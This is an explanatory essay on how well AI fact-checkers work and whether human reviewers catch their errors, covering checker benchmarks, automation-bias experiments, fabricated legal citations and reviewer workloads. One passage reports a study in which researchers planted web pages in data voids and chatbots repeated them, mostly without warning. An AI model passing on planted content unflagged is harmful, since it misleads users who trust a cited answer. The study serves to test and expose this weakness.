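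Hobbs and Hinson tested only the judging step. They used a public collection of 29,320 claims, each paired with a document and a human judgment of whether the document supports the claim. Their program, which combines verdicts from three models, had a balanced accuracy of 79.5 percent, level with the best published checker. Kumar's judges did about as well when they had the source documents.

Two of the three models, used alone, each accepted about 89 percent of the supported claims and flagged about 67 percent of the unsupported ones. If 10 sentences in a 100-sentence draft were unsupported, a checker with those rates would flag about 7 of them, along with about 10 of the 90 supported sentences, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. About 3 of the 83 sentences it passed would be unsupported.

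The same checkers can be very reliable on easy claims. When both models found a claim supported with high confidence, which happened for only a fifth of the claims, they were right 98.7 percent of the time. An editor could reasonably skim those claims and spend more time on the rest.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. On one of the 11 datasets, which contains answers to experts' questions, Hobbs and Hinson's program and the six best published systems all scored between 59 and 61 percent, not far above guessing. Either that dataset is extremely hard or a fair number of its labels are doubtful.

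### Giving the program a professional's habits

Finding evidence seems harder than judging it. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents that gathered their own evidence reached the right verdict 54 to 73 percent of the time, while models given evidence collected by people did so more than 81 percent of the time.

To improve the search, Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the published guidelines of the fact-checking service of Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, into instruction files. The files cover tasks such as tracing a quotation or deciding whether two sources are independent, and the agent chooses which ones to read at each step.

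They tried this on 491 claims using a fixed collection of documents, and on 199 newer claims using the open web. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the professional label.

| Model | Fixed collection, without guidelines | Fixed collection, with guidelines | Open web, without guidelines | Open web, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.4 | 74.2 | 39.7 | 46.7 |
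| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.9 | 69.1 | 56.4 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9 | 76.9 | – | – |

The guidelines helped every model on both sets, without any further training. Most of the gain came from better searching. The original guidelines, with all their advice on editorial policy, helped much less than the edited version.

The open-web scores are lower partly because the claims are different and some include images. Chen and colleagues also limited the agents to web pages published before the claim came out, which kept them from finding the professionals' own fact-checks. The test is therefore harder than most users would set, and probably a better guide to how well an agent checks new claims. None of the four models was among the strongest available in October 2026, so a leading model might do considerably better.

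One claim in the fixed set was that Amy Coney Barrett had explained her lack of notes at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing by saying she had seven children and was used to stupid questions. Barrett did hold up a blank notepad at the hearing, and the agent without guidelines took this as support for the whole claim. The agent with guidelines checked the quotation separately, found no original source for it, and answered "refuted", which matched the label.

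That check was better, but its verdict went slightly beyond the evidence. Searching the complete transcript could have shown that Barrett never said it. Failing to find a source is weaker evidence, so "not enough information" would have been the more careful answer.

Another claim, that 52 percent of Nigerians live in urban areas, was labeled "supported". Without the guidelines, the agent accepted estimates of 53 to 54 percent as close enough. With them, it looked for a statistic for the right year, found none, and answered that it lacked enough information, so it lost the point. Many editors would prefer the second answer. Agreement with the labels is a useful measure across hundreds of claims, but the answer that matches the label isn't always the better reasoned one.

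### Claims with sources to look up

Much of fact-checking is finding that someone has already checked the claim. Programs can be very good at this, which can make them seem better at weighing evidence than they are.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American site that rates political statements on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". They scored the models by macro F1, which is the average over the six labels of F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's uses of a label that were right and R is the share of claims with that label that the model identified. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 if all the labels were equally common.

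Without search, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and models that reason at length before answering did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search and rarely cited a page. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. A model could also have all the facts right and still be marked wrong for choosing "half true" where PolitiFact chose "mostly true".

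DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles from a searchable database, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary of the right article was among the top three results 96 percent of the time, so a model could score well by recognising the claim and copying the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't quite support their conclusion that models can connect evidence to the right verdict if they have good evidence. It does show that a model with access to a good archive can find and apply existing fact-checks, which would be useful when the same rumours recur.

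GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. Two people compared 100 of them with the original articles. One found no errors and the other found three minor ones, so even an old model did this narrow task well.

Looking up a source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 12,165 yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a Chinese search engine. They tested three search engines, three language models without search, and three systems that write the AI summaries above search results on these questions. When the systems gave a definite answer, they were right 73 to 79 percent of the time.

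The correct answer was yes for 69 percent of the questions, so a program that always answered yes would have done nearly as well as the systems, which did lean toward yes. A user who took the first definite answer from a search engine would have been right on more than 88 percent of the questions where the answer was yes, but only 32 to 45 percent of those where it was no. The language models were right on more than 77 percent of the yes questions and less than 65 percent of the no questions. This is a serious weakness for fact-checking, which often aims to establish that the answer is no.

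The answers treated as correct in this test also need some caution, because DeepSeek-R1, one of the systems being tested, assigned them after reading a passage that people had marked as relevant. Liu and colleagues report that three people reviewed 100 of these labels and reached a majority view on 97, but that figure doesn't show how often the majority agreed with DeepSeek.

*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) is the most enthusiastic recent account of machine fact-checking. Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, ran a new agent overnight on 82 images from X, a mixture of real and fake pictures, some with false captions. The agent had nearly finished by morning. Caulfield read all 82 reports and judged them better than almost anyone could produce.

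One image supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a March 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would reach shops in June 2005. It traced another image, of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, to a photograph from a film set in which he wore different clothes but held the same paper in front of the same white car.

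These checks are impressive, and readers can easily confirm them because each step links to an interview, an announcement or a photograph. But Caulfield chose them from his own tool's work. He gives no count of errors, and nobody else has graded the 82 reports. He says the output "requires human validation", and he expects fact-checkers to spend their time supervising such agents by the middle of 2027. If he is right, how much work this saves will depend on how often the reports are wrong and how quickly a person can tell.

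Caulfield points out that many of the 82 reports drew on older fact-checks. The Bieber and Cena cases relied on articles and pictures that had been online for years. The agent found and combined them, which is most of the desk work a human fact-checker would have done.

### New events

When something has just happened, a chatbot may have no reliable account to check claims against. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users on X asked the chatbot Grok whether an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport was real. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that Grok's replies contradicted one another, sometimes within a minute. Some confirmed the damage and others denied it, and they variously placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran.

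Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject with little or no reliable material online. Breaking news creates one because people start searching before reporters have found anything out. After the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, false claims that left-wing groups were responsible appeared online before any official information, and people who searched for the town's name found those claims.

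In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots use pages planted in data voids, which are topics with little online coverage. They found or created 56 data voids, published one web page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. Their page appeared in the answer in 31 percent of the conditions they tested, or 42 percent when excluding pages on new sites that search engines had to discover unaided.

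The chatbots added a warning to only 26.8 percent of the answers that used or cited the planted content. By these figures, about 22 percent of all conditions produced an answer with planted material and no warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. A user might notice on a page of search results that everything comes from one obscure website, but a fluent paragraph with a citation hides that.

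Chatbots can catch false claims about recent events once reporting exists. In June 2026 Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the falsehood. Across 30 questions built on propaganda, the six chatbots were more likely than the four search engines to challenge the false claim.

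This success helps users who would otherwise have trusted the top search result. But the article appeared at the end of August, when the chatbots could probably find weeks of coverage, so the test doesn't show what they would have answered an hour after the shelling.

Cost is another problem. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write 5,880 false or misleading articles and used AI agents to check them. For articles that looked important and hard to verify, checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. The sums can still be small. Chen's agent spent between half a cent and seven cents on each claim with OpenAI's models, which a newsroom could afford for thousands of claims.

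More money wouldn't have settled all of Huang's cases. Some of the articles attributed claims to real institutions and government agencies, and the agents couldn't confirm or refute them without consulting an expert or seeing non-public data. A person relying on public sources would have been stuck too, and would have had to telephone the agency.

Machines can establish some new facts without a reporter. Many AI companies put an invisible watermark called SynthID in the images their models make, and a program can detect it in seconds. Caulfield's agent couldn't read these marks, so he ran the check by hand on a few pictures, including one of President Kennedy having a back brace fastened. The check showed that someone had made or edited the Kennedy picture with AI. A satellite image or a seismometer can also supply evidence that no article contains yet. But none of these can establish what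 was said in a closed meeting, which requires an account from someone who was there.

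## Whether human arbiters catch errors, and whether there are enough of them

Someone who telephones an agency or reads a source to the end can settle questions that a model can't. But putting a person in charge improves the result only if that person checks the output and corrects more errors than they introduce.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, predates chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions research in settings such as aviation, where people acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems failed to flag.

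### How often people accept wrong answers

Some puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation either way. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

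That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often reach the tempting answer by themselves. The 14-point drop from working alone is a better measure of the harm, although it includes the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half its answers were wrong.

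An arbiter also has to recognise when there is too little evidence to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Each person got six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that their chatbot nearly always got wrong.

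In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 percent of the time without the chatbot and 3 percent of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent and raised confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The drop in how often people declined was about as large when the chatbot's answer appeared on screen without anyone asking for it.

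Participants could not have known that the questions were chosen so that the chatbot would get them wrong, so relying on it was more reasonable than these results make it look. Several stronger models got most of the questions right. Still, the experiments suggest that a reviewer who sees a fluent answer is less likely to conclude that nobody knows the answer.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people catch errors in work attributed to an AI. In the study, 2,784 people saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Reviewers caught 82 percent of the errors with wrong digits and about 77 percent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those that required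 them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

Reviewers also rejected correct answers. Only 21 percent accepted one correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways.

When reviewers had to correct any figure they rejected, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy barely changed. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

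### Experts, payment and feedback

Some reviewers resist bad advice much better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias in only about 7 percent of cases, and AI improved their performance overall. They were reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but this finding is based on few cases.

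*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Wrong advice misled 9.0 percent of one group and 3.9 percent of the other. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 80 percent in the puzzle experiment, which covers only the cases where people chose to consult the chatbot and it was wrong. The pathologists were also experts, and they had already formed a view. The second difference may be more useful, since an organisation can ask reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the model's.

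Paying people to be accurate has had mixed results. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that reminded them of the payment before every question, the share of correct answers among people with the chatbot rose from 11 to 16 percent. People without the chatbot, offered the same payment, got 27 percent right. Beck's team offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of reviewers, but this made no clear difference.

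Paying people and giving them immediate feedback seems to work better. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, this combination made people far more likely to override the chatbot's wrong answers, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Those answers still lowered their accuracy. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback, because if someone already knew which outputs were wrong, there would be little need for a reviewer.

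### When people and AI do better together

A person working with AI can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

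When people were better than the AI, combining the two did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

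Simple arithmetic gives another reason. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. A reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. After review, the share of right answers is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, where a is the share of answers the AI gets right, c is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, a reviewer who corrects 60 percent of wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of right ones raises accuracy to 81 percent. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 88.5 percent, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. This reviewer lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right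 more than about 86 percent of the time.

As models improve, reviewers have to get better at leaving correct answers alone, and the remaining errors will probably be harder to spot. Mistakenly rejecting a correct answer does less harm when the rejection only withholds it, as with notes on X.

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, as the third view recommends. But most of these systems involved older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

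A newer analysis covers generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

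AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages, and a second AI agent checked more. Even if the researchers had found no errors in 30 papers, the true error rate could still be nearly 10 percent, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The close match with the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies, makes the overall pattern more believable.

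People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it makes sense because a person who looks up a source contributes evidence the model lacks, while one who answers the same question again from the same material may just add errors.

### Lawyers who don't check

The experiments mostly involve people who at least look at the output. In court, lawyers have submitted text that nobody checked, although US federal rules already require them to make sure their arguments have a basis in existing law.

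The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving invented or suspect AI content. Hobbs and Hinson report that it listed 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries by November 2026. In one case they describe, a law firm's AI tool produced nine citations, eight of which were fictitious.

We can't use the database to estimate how often lawyers fail to check AI output, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and the database includes only errors that someone noticed. Often the judge or the opposing lawyer caught them. Opposing lawyers have a stronger motive to find mistakes than most reviewers do, because finding one helps their case, and text outside a courtroom usually has no such reader.

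In March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit warned a lawyer who had cited a case that didn't exist. He told Colorado Politics that he had used an AI research tool and "failed to adequately verify the results" (*10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing*, 2026).

In September, the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a person to verify filings prepared with generative AI. It adopted a version of the rule in November, the first federal appeals court to do so, according to Keckley's *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules* (2026). Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) reports that the final rule applies to all filings, whether or not the lawyer used AI. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing certifies that a human has independently verified that the cited authorities exist, that the quotations are accurate, and that each authority supports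 the point it is cited for. If the certification is false, the court can disregard the argument, strike the filing or dismiss the appeal.

Checking that a cited authority supports the point takes the most work, and it matters because many bad citations refer to real cases. Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) describes a Colorado filing that identified some cases correctly but misdescribed them, in one instance reversing the outcome. Wiki Education's staff found the same problem in AI-generated Wikipedia articles.

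It is unclear whether the rule will change much. The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* argues that certification adds little, because a lawyer who files unverified citations is already breaking the rules. It counts more than 650 US instances in 2026 alone. The objection is fair for a rule that requires only a signature, but the Tenth Circuit's rule at least lists the steps for verifying citations, so a lawyer can't plausibly claim that checking the case names was enough.

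People also make citation errors without AI. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a similar rule and issued a notice reminding lawyers of their existing duties. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reports that the notice cited a rule about bankruptcy forms instead of the one on lawyers' conduct, apparently because a digit was missing. A law firm and another judge repeated the citation, and it stayed on the court's website for more than two years.

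### Crowd workers who use models

Work that a company buys as human judgment may come from a model. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues paid crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a program that detects generated text.

In a later experiment by the same team, about 30 percent of workers used models when the instructions didn't mention them. Asking workers not to use models, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Both estimates come from summarising tasks, which chatbots do quickly, so they may not apply to tasks like picking one of two labels. They also date from a time when far fewer people used chatbots.

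This undermines some of the checks described earlier. If a developer tests a model judge against "human" labels that partly came from a similar model, the judge and the labels will agree too often. The same problem could also distort experiments on people working with AI. The 2026 analysis found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, possibly because some in the groups without AI were secretly using it. Researchers can reduce this risk by having people work in a laboratory, as Shaw and Nave did for their first experiment.

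### How readers respond to a machine's verdict

If nobody checks a claim before publication, only the reader is left to catch an error. Many readers now check claims by asking a chatbot. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans on how this affects readers.

Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale from 1 to 5, then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot searched the web. One version used left-leaning news sites and presented itself as left-leaning, while another used right-leaning sites and presented itself as right-leaning. The chatbot gave the correct verdict on 80 to 91 percent of headlines, depending on the version and whether the headline was true.

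The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot correct | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, chatbot correct | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as when it correctly called a false one false. People were less easily persuaded to trust a false headline. The chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference, and people generally moved towards its verdict even when they saw it as politically opposed to them.

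Most of this movement is sensible, since the chatbot was usually right. But if readers follow right and wrong verdicts alike, they add little checking of their own. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect, because people had to talk to the chatbot and then immediately rate the same headline again, so it was fairly obvious what the researchers were looking for.

An earlier experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024) was less encouraging. He and colleagues summarise it as finding that fact-checks from ChatGPT didn't necessarily make people better at telling accurate headlines from inaccurate ones. The newer chatbots had an advantage because they were instructed to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

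### The supply of fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are handling more AI-generated material. Full Fact, the British charity, reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that 24 percent of the fact checks it published involved confirmed or suspected AI content, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Because its staff choose which claims to check, the figure doesn't measure AI's share of all false claims. Still, unless the team grows, the increase leaves them less time for everything else.

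Social media companies, at least, are cutting their funding for human fact-checkers. Meta used to pay outside organisations to check posts in the United States, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that it would rely on a system like Community Notes instead.

Fewer fact-checkers would also mean worse machine checks. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and it recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's article, while others were still wrong after the article was published.

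Volunteers are an alternative to paid staff, but newer ones have been less likely to stay. According to the news site Indicator, 63 percent of the people who joined Community Notes in the first half of 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44 percent of those who joined in the second half of 2024. The work also depends on a small group, as the top 1 percent of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes in 2024.

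One of Indicator's writers and two colleagues tested whether newcomers stay more involved if their first note is published. They compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 needed for publication with those whose first note scored just below it. Notes this close to the threshold should be about equally good, so publication probably explains any difference in what the newcomers did next. Those whose first note was published were 5 percent more likely to write another.

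The effect this test found is too small to explain the losses, so something else must be driving most people away. The share of notes that X published fell from 13.1 percent in March 2024 to 8.2 percent in May 2025. If first notes followed the same trend, about 5 more newcomers in 100 missed the encouragement of having their first note published, which would reduce the number who continued by roughly a quarter of a percent. Over a similar period, the share of newcomers who wrote a second note within four months fell from 67 to 54 percent.

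More writers wouldn't solve the whole problem, either, because notes on X are already short of ratings.

### Ways to ration human review

An organisation with too few reviewers has to choose what they check. Suppose a company's models produce 10,000 short factual claims a day, and 500 of them are wrong. Beck's reviewers spent about 48 seconds on each table once they were used to the task. At that speed, checking all 10,000 claims would take about 133 hours, or 6 hours 40 minutes for each of 20 reviewers. If they caught 77 percent of the errors, the rate at which Beck's reviewers caught figures from the wrong year or category, they would miss 115.

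Suppose the company has only four reviewers, who can check 2,000 claims a day. They could check a random sample, or they could use a program to select claims, such as the checkers in Hobbs and Hinson's test that accepted about 89 percent of supported claims and flagged about 67 percent of unsupported ones. At those rates, it would flag 335 of the wrong claims and 1,045 of the right ones. The reviewers could check those 1,380 and have time for 620 more, which they could draw at random from the claims the program passed.

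| Method | Claims reviewed | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 10,000 | 133 | 385 | 115 |
| Random sample | 2,000 | 27 | 77 | 423 |
| Flagged claims only | 1,380 | 18 | 258 | 242 |
| Flagged claims and a random sample of the rest | 2,000 | 27 | 267 | 233 |

Reviewing only the flagged claims catches two-thirds as many errors as checking everything, in about a seventh of the time. Checking a random sample is an inefficient way to remove errors, but it lets the company estimate how many there are. If reviewers find 77 errors in a random sample of 2,000 claims, and the company knows that they catch 77 percent of errors, it can estimate that about 5 percent of all its claims are wrong, give or take a point. The 620 random checks in the last row catch only about nine more errors, but the company needs them to estimate how many errors the program misses.

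The company therefore needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it can measure by planting errors, as Beck's team did. This catch rate can matter more than the number of claims reviewed. If reviewers catch only 31 percent of errors, as people did when they had to understand the rules, 20 of them checking every claim leave 345 errors. Four reviewers who check only the flagged claims and catch 77 percent of the errors in them leave 242.

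The example is optimistic in some ways. Forty-eight seconds is enough to find a number in a table, but reading a source to see whether it supports a claim takes much longer. At ten minutes a claim, checking everything would take 250 people. The table's figures also depend on people and the program missing different errors. If they tend to miss the same ones, human review adds less than the table suggests, and extra random checks by equally hurried people won't reveal the problem.

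Choosing what to review by the model's confidence is riskier, because models make some errors consistently and with high confidence. Hobbs and Hinson cite a test on 495 claims in which a cheap model passed a claim to a stronger one only when it was unsure. The savings depended on how many claims it passed on, and its confidence contributed little. The test sent doubtful claims to another model, but a company choosing claims for people to review would face the same difficulty.

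Reviewers can also choose what to check by how much harm an error would do. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 pieces of false AI content from 2025 and early 2026. Researchers judged that 46 could cause or contribute to specific harm, such as violence, financial loss or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that a short-staffed team could safely leave many falsehoods for later. Someone still has to look at each item long enough to judge whether it could cause harm.
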